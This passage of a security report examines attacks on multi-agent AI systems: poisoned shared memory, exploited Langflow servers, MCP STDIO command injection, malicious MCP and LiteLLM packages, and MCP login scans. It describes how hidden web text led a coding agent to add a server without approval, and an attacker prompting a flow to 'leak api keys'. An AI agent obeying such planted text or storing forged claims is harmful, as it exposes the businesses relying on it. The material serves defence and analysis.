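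If the manufacturer's agent asks to pay an invoice and the workflow pauses for approval, the framework should use the saved request to make the payment after approval, without asking the model again. But it must confirm that the model made the request before the pause. Strands, an open-source framework from Amazon, has a narrow rule for restoring such requests, but in early August it also had a broader one that ran any tool request in the latest message. The broader rule is dangerous only if an application lets outsiders add structured messages or change the message history.

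A false statement is harder to deal with because the software works as intended. Suppose the manufacturer's reading agent summarises a forged letter and writes to the shared memory that the bracket supplier has changed banks. Three weeks later, the paying agent looks up the supplier and finds the new account number. The entry is correctly formatted, and one of the manufacturer's own agents wrote it. LangGraph's strict mode would load it because a bank account number is ordinary text.

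The rival who entered the manufacturer's A2A conversation could poison its history in the same way. But the attacker here needs no login or identifier, only a letter that one agent accepts as true.

Wang and Mannby found that a strong model was more likely to accept a forgery when a sub-agent's report didn't mention that its provenance was missing. A three-week-old memory entry may leave out even more, and the agent that wrote it may no longer have the letter, but their experiment didn't test delayed reading. Forkast (2026), in a preview of the Black Hat talk, says that attackers can plant instructions that take effect several turns later or spread between agents, but doesn't say how often this works. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that poisoned memory was also among four attacks on agents that research teams published within ten days in July. Researchers have therefore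 shown that poisoning is possible, but a company can't judge from these reports how likely it is to succeed.

#### Cleaning up afterwards

An update can fix a deserialization flaw, but it won't remove a false bank account already saved in memory. If the manufacturer knows when the forged letter arrived, it can restore the workflow to a checkpoint from before then. That won't necessarily remove the account from a separate long-term memory, or correct an order that another agent has already placed because of it.

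Digital signatures don't help much here, because the entry was already false when the reading agent wrote it. They would also have failed against the Microsoft flaw, because the framework itself saved the payload.

Recording each entry's source document and the agent that wrote it would help more. The paying agent could then treat anything based on a supplier's letter as the supplier's claim, and ordinary software could block any bank details taken from memory. An expiry date would limit how long an unnoticed error could cause trouble, though the agents would also have to look up correct facts again.

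### How much of this is new?

Any web application that stores data for its users can suffer from SQL injection, unsafe deserialization or a missing login check. morphic says in *The Runtime Is the Bug* that security teams have known most of the Black Hat bug types for decades. Tal agrees, saying that people were so busy attacking models that they weren't "looking at the basics". The LangGraph attack would work the same way against a single agent, because a single agent saves checkpoints too. If the manufacturer replaced its agents with one model but kept the same SQLite checkpointer and search page, the risk would remain.

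Even the delayed attack on Microsoft's framework has an old counterpart. On a badly written website, one visitor can post a comment containing a script that runs in the next visitor's browser. Web developers prevent this by converting the comment into characters that a browser will only display. No equally reliable conversion exists for text that a language model reads, so false or hostile statements in memory are harder to make safe than hostile scripts. But this difficulty comes from using a language model, so a single agent with a long memory has it too.

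Using several agents increases the risk mainly because they share memory. A single agent can mislead only its later self, but if *n* agents read and write the same memory, there are *n* × (*n* − 1) ways for one to mislead another, which is six for three agents and 90 for ten. The differences in their access rights matter more, because an agent that reads messages from strangers may write something that an agent with payment rights later reads. The developer would then have separated the two agents' tools but left the agents connected through their memory.

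A shared server also makes code execution more damaging. If ten agents run on it, the attacker may get the credentials of all ten. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a similar problem on Google's AI platform, where one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. Combining the ten agents into one wouldn't reduce the loss, because that agent would need all the same credentials. Running them on separate servers with separate databases would limit the loss, but there would be more systems to maintain.

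State also tends to last longer when a job passes between several agents and people. The bracket purchase might wait days for a credit report and then for the manager's approval, and a checkpoint saved before a security fix may be loaded after it. But a single agent waiting for the same approval has to keep its state just as long. In either case, the manufacturer should check the supplier's account number again when the workflow resumes, because the saved copy may be days old.

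## Langflow: attacks on a live orchestration server

By late August 2026, CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed six flaws in Langflow, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026).

Developers build a workflow in Langflow by connecting boxes on a screen. One box might call a model and another might search a database. The server saves the workflow, which Langflow calls a flow, and runs it on request. Each box contains Python code, and users can write their own, so the server has to run code that users supply.

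If the manufacturer builds its bracket workflow this way, the server needs an API key for the model, a password for the parts database and a credential for the cloud service that stores suppliers' documents. Clark (2026), in *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255*, reports that flows often hold such keys directly in the settings of their boxes. Other keys are in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts, or in a text file named .env. Anyone who can run code with the server's access rights can read all of them.

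Langflow also logs visitors in automatically by default, which is convenient on a developer's laptop but dangerous when the server is public. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, wrote in a post quoted by The Hacker News (2026) that one request without a password is enough to get a valid session.

### The flaws from 2025

Langflow can check whether a user's code is valid. In versions before 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could run this check without logging in. The check accepted only imports and function definitions, which it then executed. Defining a Python function normally doesn't run its body, but Python evaluates some parts of the definition immediately, such as the default values of the function's inputs. An attacker could put a command in a default value, and the server would run it during the check.

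Censys' *May 7 Advisory* (2025) dates the disclosure of this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, to April 9, 2025. CISA added it to the catalogue on May 5 and gave federal agencies until May 26 to deal with it, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025).

Attackers were still using it more than a year later. *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) describes attackers who used it to install a program that floods other computers with traffic. They wanted the server's network connection and apparently had no interest in its AI agents.

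A second flaw from 2025, CVE-2025-34291, involves a failure to check where a request came from. The Hacker News reports that MuddyWater, a hacking group backed by the Iranian state, has used it, but doesn't name the targets or say what the group took.

### Twenty hours from advisory to attack

Langflow lets the owner of a flow share it by link so that strangers can run it without an account. The server is supposed to load the saved flow from its database. Until March 2026, however, a request could include a replacement flow, and the server would run any Python code in it. This vulnerability, CVE-2026-33017, let anyone with permission to use a shared flow run their own code on the server with a single request and no login.

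Aviral Srivastava, who reported the flaw on February 26, explained in The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) that requiring a login would have broken the sharing feature. The better fix was to stop accepting replacements for what the owner had saved, so that strangers could run only the saved version. Srivastava also traced the flaw to the same Python call as CVE-2025-3248. The 2025 update had closed one route to that call but left another open.

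The project's advisory appeared on March 17 at 20:05 UTC, according to OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026). The security company Sysdig saw the first attempted attack at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours later. No exploit code was public at the time. Sysdig concludes in *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) that attackers worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable web address and explained how an attacker could inject code.

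Sysdig was watching honeypots, deliberately vulnerable servers set up to observe attackers. The first visitors ran automated scans to check whether the servers would execute a command. A few hours later, others listed files and tried to install more software. Between 24 and 30 hours after the advisory, one attacker copied the environment variables, searched for databases and .env files, and read the secrets in the .env files. The activity came from six IP addresses but probably fewer people, because four addresses sent identical code and the other two sent stolen data to the same server.

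The 20-hour figure is the time until somebody attacked Sysdig's honeypots, which the company set up only after the advisory came out. Attackers may have hit other servers sooner. Sysdig also says the stolen keys gave access to connected databases, but names no company that lost data this way.

#### Was there a fix to install?

Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that CISA listed the flaw on March 25 and gave federal agencies a deadline of April 8. At first, the fix was available only in a development version. CrowdSec dates the finished version, 1.9.0, to April 14, six days after the deadline. Teams that didn't want to run the development version could follow Sysdig's advice and block the vulnerable address or turn off public flows.

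Version 1.9.0 may not have fully fixed the problem either. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* describes another way to run code through the same sharing feature, fixed in 1.9.2. The two records may partly describe the same fault, or the first fix may have been incomplete. In either case, a careful team would install at least 1.9.2.

### Running another user's flow

CVE-2026-55255, which attackers began to exploit on June 25, 2026, is closer to the problem that Lotfi and colleagues found in A2A's conversations. A program can run a flow by sending the server either the flow's name or its identifier. Langflow checked who owned the flow when it received the name, but not when it received the identifier. Anyone with a login could therefore run another user's flow, and the flow would use its owner's keys.

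The identifier contains 122 random bits, so there are about 5 × 10³⁶ possibilities, too many to guess. But the attacker Clark observed asked the server for a list of flows, received the identifiers, and used one 20 seconds later. A long random identifier is therefore a poor substitute for an ownership check.

The attacker ran the flow twice with the input "leak api keys". Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) says the attacker used the flaw to harvest secrets, but Clark describes only the two requests and doesn't report that any keys came back. Such requests may often fail, because a framework can add a key to an outgoing request without showing it to the model. But an attacker may not need to see the key. If the flow can search a customer database, the attacker can use it as a confused deputy by asking it for customer records.

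The same attacker put much more effort into CVE-2026-33017, with one wave of attempts on June 22 and about four more on June 25. Each tried to make the server download malware, but the malware never arrived. Clark argues that this shows a high CVSS score is a poor guide to what attackers will exploit, because the attacker preferred CVE-2026-33017, which scored 9.3, to CVE-2026-55255, which scored 9.9. But OSV's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) gives theந latter only 8.4. The two ratings differ only on whether the attack is easy or difficult to carry out. By OSV's rating, the attacker preferred the higher-scoring flaw, which is not surprising.

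Clark considers CVE-2026-55255 most serious on a shared hosting service. Such a service may isolate each customer's code, so an attacker who used CVE-2026-33017 would be confined to their own environment. CVE-2026-55255 bypasses this isolation because the service itself runs the victim's flow. On a company's own server, an attacker who can already run code gains nothing from CVE-2026-55255.

CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog on July 7 and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Clark and OSV give 1.9.1 as the fixed version, Help Net Security gives 1.9.2, and NVD's *CVE-2026-55255* entry lists both.

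### More flaws, and more attackers

*Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity) lists 12 Langflow flaws that attackers had exploited by mid-August 2026. Before 2026, there was evidence of exploitation for only one of them. Of the others, CVE-2026-5027 lets an attacker save a file anywhere on the server, which can allow them to run code. CVE-2026-33497 lets an attacker read files, including the key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens, which they could use to forge a login.

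| Flaw | Access needed | Fixed in | Added to CISA's catalogue | What attackers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | None | 1.3.0 | May 5, 2025 | Installed traffic-flooding software and a cryptocurrency miner |
| CVE-2026-33017 | None | 1.9.0 | March 25, 2026 | Copied environment variables and secrets, tried to install malware |
| CVE-2026-5027 | None if automatic login is on | 1.9.0 | Not by late August 2026 | Ran a program that collects credentials |
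| CVE-2026-55255 | A login and a flow's identifier | 1.9.1 or 1.9.2 | July 7, 2026 | Ran a flow and asked it for API keys |
| CVE-2026-33497 | None | 1.7.1 | Not by late August 2026 | Sent requests that could read the signing key |

The attacks continued in the autumn. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported on September 1 that attackers were using CVE-2026-0768, which also lets them run code without logging in. *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported further attempts to exploit a critical flaw on October 18.

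### Were 7,000 servers under attack?

Clark writes that about 7,000 servers were "under attack" through CVE-2026-33017, but gives no source. The Hacker News published the same figure in June as the number of Langflow servers that anyone on the internet could reach. It credited Censys, a company that scans the internet for visible machines. The Stack also credits Censys and calls the servers exposed. The figure therefore doesn't show how many servers were vulnerable or had been broken into.

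In May 2025, Censys found 1,156 reachable Langflow servers. Of these, 360 appeared to run a version vulnerable to CVE-2025-3248, 287 had the fix, and 509 didn't reveal their version. Those shares can't be applied to 2026, because the flaws and versions have changed. Reiter and colleagues at VulnCheck say they can see "hundreds" of active and vulnerable hosts.

VulnCheck also recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on its own honeypots, but the same honeypot can be compromised repeatedly. So there is strong evidence that criminals look for Langflow servers and know what to take from them, but much weaker evidence about how many companies they have harmed.

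### Why one break-in yields so many keys

An attacker had more time on one of VulnCheck's honeypots, which VulnCheck put online on May 12, 2026, with automatic login enabled. The attacker got in through CVE-2026-5027 and was typing commands by May 20. On May 30, the attacker ran a program that collected credentials for about 20 seconds and sent them to an outside machine. The server was still connected to the attacker's control channel when VulnCheck investigated on June 8.

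On a real server, those 20 seconds could have exposed every service the workflows use. Suppose the manufacturer runs ten flows on one Langflow server, and each flow needs three credentials that no other flow uses. One break-in could expose up to 30 credentials, compared with three if each flow had its own server. This comparison assumes that the attacker finds only one of the ten servers. If all ten run the same unpatched version on the public internet, an automated scan will probably find them all.

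The bracket workflow could also lose the protection of separating the reading agent from the paying agent. If both run in the same server process, an attacker who takes over that process can use the paying agent's key without having to persuade a model to do anything.

Attackers can also use stolen keys to cause damage beyond the server. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, told SC Media that the harm to connected systems, such as corrupted document stores, could far exceed that of the original break-in. This forecast is reasonable for keys that can change data as well as read it.

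#### Would a single agent be safer?

A single agent with the same tools would need the same keys. If the manufacturer built it in Langflow and left the server open to the internet, every attack that runs code on the server would work just as well.

A single-agent server would still be safer. It would hold the keys for one job, while a shared orchestrator tends to accumulate the keys of every team that builds on it. It also wouldn't need most of the features that attackers exploited. Checking new code and accepting replacement flows help people design workflows, but a finished agent can run as an ordinary program without them. So can a finished workflow with three agents, which the manufacturer could design on a Langflow server inside the company and run elsewhere. Much of the extra risk therefore comes from putting the design tool on the internet, and relatively little from the number of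 agents.

### Limiting what a thief can use

The manufacturer could keep its credentials in a credential store, a separate service that releases each one only when a flow needs it. An attacker who copied the environment variables would then not get the database password. But the server must log in to the store, and an attacker who controls the server can use the same login. If that login can fetch all 30 credentials, the manufacturer gains little more than a record of who requested which credential.

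The store helps more if each flow runs in its own process, under its own account, and can fetch only its own three keys. An attacker who takes over one flow's process then gets three keys instead of 30. This works only if the processes are isolated from each other and the main Langflow server can't fetch keys for all of them. In a stricter design, the flow never receives a key. It sends each request to a separate program, which checks the request, adds the key and passes it on. An attacker can still send requests while in control of the flow, but can't steal the keys to use or sell later.

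Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen copy is useful. In VulnCheck's case, nine days passed between the theft and the investigation, and an ordinary API key would have worked the whole time. A credential that expired after 15 minutes would soon have been useless to anyone who bought it. But this attacker still had access to the server and could have collected a new credential every 15 minutes. Short lifetimes therefore work best when someone also detects the intruder and removes their access.

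Some services only offer keys that last until someone cancels them. For those, the manufacturer can cap spending or restrict the key to its own network. Cashdollar recommends restricting the server's outgoing connections, which would also have made it harder to send out the stolen credentials.

Updating Langflow doesn't cancel a key that an attacker has already copied. Sysdig therefore advises owners of exposed servers to replace their API keys, database passwords and cloud credentials as a precaution. CrowdSec gives similar advice for the key that signs logins. If the owner replaces that key before installing the update, an attacker can use the same flaw to read the new one.

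## MCP servers and packages: risks from the software supply chain

An attacker doesn't need to break into a server if its owner installs the attacker's code. The manufacturer's developers probably wrote only a small part of the software behind the bracket purchase. The rest comes from other people:

- framework packages such as LangGraph, and the smaller packages they depend on
- protocol libraries, which handle MCP and A2A messages
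- MCP servers, which run on the manufacturer's machines or on someone else's
- skills, which are folders of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job
- remote agents, such as the supplier's quoting agent

The manufacturer can keep and inspect its own copy of most of these, but not of a remote agent, whose operator can change the model or its instructions without the manufacturer installing anything.

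### How a setting becomes a command

An MCP client can connect to a server over a network or through standard input and output (STDIO). With STDIO, the client starts the server as a program on its own machine, and the two exchange text directly. This suits a tool that only reads local files, because the tool then needs no network address.

The client starts the program with a command that the developer puts in a configuration, such as one that runs Python with a certain file. The MCP library passes the command to the operating system, which runs it. The library then tries to connect to the new program. If the program isn't an MCP server, the library reports an error, but only after the command has run, so a command that deletes files would already have deleted them.

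This is safe as long as only people already allowed to run commands on the machine can edit the configuration. On a laptop, that is the owner. It becomes dangerous when a product lets somebody else fill in the command.

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that many products did that. OX, which sells software security tools, made more than 30 disclosures to developers and ran commands on six live platforms. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways an attacker can reach the configuration.

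| Way in | Example | What the product allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A settings page | Langflow | Anyone could get a session without a password and add a server with any command |
| A settings page with a list of permitted programs | Flowise | One permitted program has an option that runs any other command |
| A file that a coding agent can edit | Windsurf | Hidden text on a web page made the agent add a server, which started without the user's approval |
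| A direct network request | Letta | The settings page offered only network connections, but the server behind it still accepted STDIO |

The flaws aren't equally serious. To exploit the one in LiteLLM, a gateway to different companies' models, an attacker needs an account. An attacker also needs one for Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications, but anybody can register. Langflow's flaw adds less risk than it seems to, because automatic login already gives strangers much the same power without MCP.

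According to the advisory, Windsurf was the only coding tool OX tested that an attacker could take over without any action by the user. Each of the others needed at least one action from the user, who might not have seen what the change would do. OX's summary contradicts the advisory by also listing Cursor as a tool that could be taken over without user action.

### Is this a flaw in MCP?

Anthropic told OX that the behaviour was "expected". In a longer statement to OX, quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic said this wasn't a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the file. LangChain, whose adapter passes commands to the MCP library, also called the behaviour expected.

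Anthropic's answer fits most coding tools but not Langflow or Letta, where a stranger supplies the command over the internet and the server's owner never sees an approval request.

VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* makes a stronger case for Anthropic's position, although Anthropic didn't respond to VentureBeat's questions. STDIO exists to start programs. Restricting which programs the library can start would break legitimate uses, and an attacker could still put harmful code inside a genuine MCP server.

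OX replies that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to discover the danger. It proposed that the library either run only commands the developer had set up in advance, or require the developer to switch on a setting with an alarming name before running any others. Nine days after OX first made contact in January, Anthropic updated its security guidance to recommend caution with STDIO, but OX says this fixed nothing.

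Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, argues that OX has singled out MCP for something developers' tools have done for years. Jupyter, a popular data analysis program, also runs whatever command it finds in certain configuration files. Hirschberg, a co-founder of ARMO, another security vendor, accepts that OX found real bugs in individual products.

Hirschberg's most useful example is Git, which by design runs hook scripts from a particular folder. In 2024, researchers found that a specially made repository could write its own script into that folder while being cloned. This was a vulnerability, with a severity score of 9.0, because it let a stranger's input reach a place reserved for the owner.

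By that test, the developers who connected a web page or network request to the command are mostly responsible for the Langflow and Letta cases. But OX lists five similar flaws that other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026. When so many developers make the same mistake, the library's design has probably contributed to it.

A setting with an alarming name seems a reasonable remedy. It would warn developers just before they made the mistake, though it wouldn't block an attacker. STDIO could still start any program, so Anthropic's best argument doesn't count against the setting. Existing applications would need a small change. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* points out that Anthropic still maintains the main MCP libraries, although the Linux Foundation now governs the protocol, so Anthropic could have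 added the setting.

OX's case for a list of permitted commands is weaker, because its own researchers got around Flowise's list in a single step. Such a list has to specify the whole command, including the options, and not just the program name.

Hirschberg notes that tools such as Git rely on a person to review a configuration file before anything runs it. A coding agent can now rewrite that file because of an instruction on a web page. Hirschberg suggests copying the tool direnv, which stores a fingerprint of the file the user approved and requires new approval after any edit. This would help with the Windsurf attack if the approval request also showed the command.

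VentureBeat reported that by May 1, 2026, LiteLLM, Flowise, DocsGPT and Bisheng had released fixes, but Windsurf had no confirmed fix. The Model Context Protocol project lists isolating STDIO programs among its security group's topics, so the protocol itself may still change.

### What do 150 million downloads and 200,000 servers mean?

Most headlines about OX's report used one or both of these figures. Neither counts systems that an attacker has broken into.

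On one page, OX Security describes the 150 million as downloads of the MCP libraries in four programming languages. MCPProxy (2026), a vendor of MCP security software, describes the same figure as downloads of the affected packages, which could include products such as LiteLLM. These descriptions count different things, and OX doesn't show how it calculated the figure.

Download counts don't show how many users a library has. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* calls the download figure unverified and says automated builds and mirror sites inflate such counts. If the manufacturer's build system fetched a fresh copy of the library 50 times a day, one application would account for 18,250 downloads a year. That application might also never give outsiders access to its configuration.

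OX found about 7,000 servers on public internet addresses with STDIO active, and VentureBeat says OX extrapolated from these to "up to" 200,000 vulnerable instances. That implies that about one server in 29 is public, but neither OX nor VentureBeat explains the ratio. OX also doesn't say how it detected STDIO from outside. A STDIO connection has no network address, so the scan presumably found web applications that use MCP rather than the connections themselves.

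The estimate was later presented with more certainty. A later page from OX Security advertises "200K+ exposed servers", which turns an upper limit into a minimum. VentureBeat's article explains that the number was an extrapolation, but ends by saying that OX "documented" 200,000 servers.

The best-supported number is six, the count of live platforms on which OX Security ran commands. OX was testing them, so even these weren't criminal break-ins. Counts of public servers also depend heavily on who does the scanning. For Langflow alone, OX counted just over 915, while Censys later counted about 7,000.

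### postmark-mcp: an email tool that kept copies

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025, a developer copied the code of Postmark's official MCP server and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Koi, a security company, found that the early versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to the developer's own address.

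The agent asked the tool to send an email, and the tool's code added an extra recipient that appeared nowhere else. The leak didn't require a model to make a mistake, so better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have prevented it. An ordinary program using the same package would have leaked the same emails. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent had used this package to place orders, the developer would have received every price and delivery date.

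Koi warns that a tool can behave well for months before it turns malicious. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates that package's first release to September 15 and its malicious version to September 17, just two days later. A public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed nine days later, on September 26.

Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 in total. Both can be true because the package was on npm for less than two weeks. Koi assumed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use, each by a separate organisation, and that each of these 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. This gives its estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, which Koi calls a guess. However, one company's build system may account for many of the active downloads.

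Koi doesn't identify a victim or a specific stolen email. The harm could still have been serious, because business software uses email for invoices and password resets. After Koi contacted the developer, who didn't reply, the developer deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies already installed would have kept sending emails to the developer.

### LiteLLM: stolen publishing rights

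The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 was separate from the STDIO flaw in the same product. Many agent frameworks and MCP servers use LiteLLM, so a company can have it installed without having chosen it.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used on its own code. Attackers had compromised Trivy and probably used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. They then bypassed the project's normal release process and uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. The code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

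The malicious code collected passwords, cloud credentials, SSH keys and environment variables, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In the second version, the attackers added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the code could steal data even when no program used LiteLLM.

#### How long was it available?

LiteLLM says the first malicious version appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24 and that PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes. Integrity360, a security company, reports that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, 69 minutes after the upload. These timelines are hard to reconcile, since PyPI is unlikely to have blocked the packages before anyone knew about the attack. The packages were gone from PyPI altogether by 16:00. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded it before then to check their systems, and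 this longer period is the safer one to use.

FutureSearch found the attack because a mistake in the malware made it start so many copies of itself that the researchers' computer crashed. A more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for much longer.

#### How much damage did it do?

LiteLLM's update does not include a victim count. VentureBeat links a package that spent 40 minutes on PyPI, which matches LiteLLM's account, to the theft of four terabytes of data, including references to Meta's training methods. Meta froze its partnership with the company that lost the data, and a class action followed within five days. If the link is correct, the LiteLLM package was available for hours at most but did far more harm than researchers have shown postmark-mcp to have done.

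The difference probably has more to do with access than with time. The email tool could copy only the emails that passed through it. LiteLLM often runs on servers that hold many credentials, and an attacker who steals them can use them to reach other systems even after the package is removed.

### Which defence fits which component?

#### Pinned versions

A developer pins a package by requesting one exact version instead of the latest. A stricter pin also records a fingerprint of the file, so the installation fails if someone has replaced the file. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program and everything it needs to run, used pinned packages and was unaffected.

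The pin has to cover indirect packages too. A company might have pinned its agent framework and still received the malicious LiteLLM if the framework accepted any version of it. MCP configurations often start a server through npx, which downloads and runs packages, and npx may fetch a newer version unless the configuration gives a version number. The manufacturer can pin a skill by keeping its own copy, which is worthwhile because strangers publish skills too. MCPProxy mentions 341 malicious skills in the registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

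Pinning also keeps old flaws, which is dangerous when attackers exploit a flaw within a day of its advisory, as they did with Langflow. A compromise is to wait a week before installing routine updates but install security fixes immediately. A week's wait would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions but might not have stopped postmark-mcp, whose public malware record took nine days to appear.

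#### Signatures and registries

A signature could have exposed the fake LiteLLM versions if the project had stored its signing key separately from the stolen credentials and users had checked the signature. LiteLLM has since started signing its Docker images, but the attackers had replaced its Python packages. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed every version, just as a dishonest firm can sign its Agent Card. A signature would therefore have helped only users who checked whether the signer was the real Postmark.

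A registry, or catalogue of components, can do that comparison for everyone and reject suspicious submissions. OX Security submitted a harmless imitation of a malicious MCP server to 11 registries, and nine accepted it. OX's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* says GitHub's registry blocked it. OX therefore advises companies to install servers only from official registries. Registries also have to check every update, because an inspection of postmark-mcp on its first day would have found a working email tool. Both cases fit the category of missing integrity checks, which the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) treats as a separate threat from weak logins and access rules.

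#### Inventories and scanners

A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every component in a system and its version. A company can use it to check quickly whether it has installed a malicious release, but the inventory doesn't block anything. Without an inventory, LiteLLM's users had to search old build records, and the project published scripts to help them. Koi says MCP servers often don't appear in any inventory because developers install them on their own. The manufacturer would have to look for MCP configuration files on developers' laptops as well as on its servers.

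Scanners can search those components for known or suspicious code. Some also run a program to see what it does, which is harder with MCP servers because many don't start without the right settings. *Rethinking MCP Security*, a study of public MCP servers, collected 64,611 projects and could prepare 37,288 of them (58%) for this kind of testing. Using a scanner also adds a supply chain risk, as it did for LiteLLM's developers with Trivy, because the scanner is another outside program with access to the company's code.

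#### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files, credentials and network addresses a program can reach. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* recommends running each MCP server without access to the user's home folder and blocking outgoing connections by default. Such a sandbox would limit the damage from an injected STDIO command. It could also have stopped the malicious version of LiteLLM from sending stolen credentials to an unfamiliar address, though it could not have blocked access to every credential, because LiteLLM needs some to work.

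It would have done little against postmark-mcp. An email tool must be able to contact Postmark, and the stolen copies left through Postmark like any other email. The manufacturer could have stopped them only with a rule about recipients, for example that purchasing emails go only to approved suppliers. The service that sends the emails would have to enforce this rule, because the malicious tool could ignore it.

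| Component | What a pin keeps the same | What else helps most | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework package or protocol library | The code, if the pin covers indirect packages | An inventory and limits on outgoing connections | The pinned version has a flaw |
| MCP server on the company's machine | The code, if the configuration gives an exact version | A sandbox and limits on what each tool may do | The server misuses access that it needs |
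| Skill | The instructions and scripts | A person who reads both before use | The skill tells the agent to download something new |
| MCP server run by another company | Nothing on that company's machine | Narrow credentials and fixed result fields | The server returns false results |
| Remote agent | At most the Agent Card | Narrow credentials, fixed fields and regular tests | The agent's behaviour changes between tests |

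### Why pinning doesn't work on a remote agent

Pinning works because the company runs its own copy of the code. The supplier has only the credit-check agent's address and Agent Card. The card can stay the same while the credit firm switches to a cheaper model, rewrites the agent's instructions or installs a malicious version of LiteLLM. The card may include a version number, but the credit firm decides when to change it.

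The change doesn't have to be hostile. Wang and Mannby's experiments suggest that a cheaper model could accept forged documents that its predecessor rejected. The credit firm might see the switch as a routine saving and have no reason to tell its customers.

The supplier could use the contract to require the operator to announce changes. It could also ask the agent every week about the same 20 companies, whose credit histories are known, and investigate if the answers changed. This would probably catch a switch to a much worse model. A dishonest operator could recognise the 20 companies and answer those correctly, so the supplier would have to vary them. Even then, the tests would show how the agent behaved last week, not how it will treat the manufacturer's request today.

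### What a single agent would inherit

None of the attacks in the STDIO dispute or on users of postmark-mcp and LiteLLM needed a second agent. The manufacturer would face the same risks and need the same defences if it gave a single agent the same email tool, model gateway and MCP library. It would also depend on the company that hosts its model. That company can change the model's behaviour, much as a remote agent's operator can change the agent's, although many providers let customers choose a fixed version.

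The single agent would reduce supply-chain risk partly by using less outside code, but mostly by not relying on other companies' agents, whose packages the manufacturer can't list. Suppose each of the three companies in the bracket purchase had a 5% chance of installing a malicious package in a given year. If those chances were independent, the chance of at least one company installing one would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. In practice the companies probably share popular packages such as LiteLLM, so one bad release is more likely to affect all three at once.

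If the supplier used a web form instead of an agent, the form would also depend on third-party packages, but it wouldn't need a model gateway or the credentials that go with it. An attacker who got in through one of those packages would probably find less to steal.

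## How mature the security of these systems is

Scans of the public internet are better evidence than individual attacks of how well protected a typical MCP server or A2A agent is, because scans cover careful operators as well as careless ones.

### How many MCP servers require a login?

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger of two recent scans. The researchers collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sent each one the greeting that opens an MCP connection. Of these, 7,973 replied as an MCP server should. The researchers checked 100 of those by hand and found one mistake. Of the servers that replied correctly, 3,233 (41%) offered their tools without a login.

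*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 tested servers didn't use OAuth. This figure includes any server without OAuth, even one protected by an API key. In one of Padilla's four scans in July 2026, only 106 of 464 servers let anyone use their tools without a credential.

| What counts as a failure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No login of any kind | 41% of 7,973 servers | 23% of 464 servers |
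| No OAuth | 70% of 7,973 servers | 92% of 414 servers |

The definition makes more difference than the choice of scan. Padilla nevertheless wrongly describes the 91.8% as the rate of "unauthenticated servers". There is some reason to distrust API keys and similar fixed tokens, because Padilla found several that were empty or easy to guess. The sample of 414 servers also over-represents open ones, because Padilla couldn't test servers that rejected every message.

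A server without a login isn't necessarily dangerous. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of these servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone read more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. Padilla found that 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared three days later, which also suggests that many were experiments.

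Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run commands on the server without a login. The count relies on the tools' names and descriptions, and one server can offer many such tools, so the number of servers open to takeover may be fewer than 687. Padilla worked alone with a self-built scanner and hasn't yet measured how often it raises false alarms.

Neither scan covers MCP servers that run on a user's own machine or inside a company's network. These servers may well be the majority, and nobody can count them from outside.

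#### A login can have flaws too

Zhou and colleagues also tested servers that do use OAuth, and found at least one flaw in every one of the 119 they tested.

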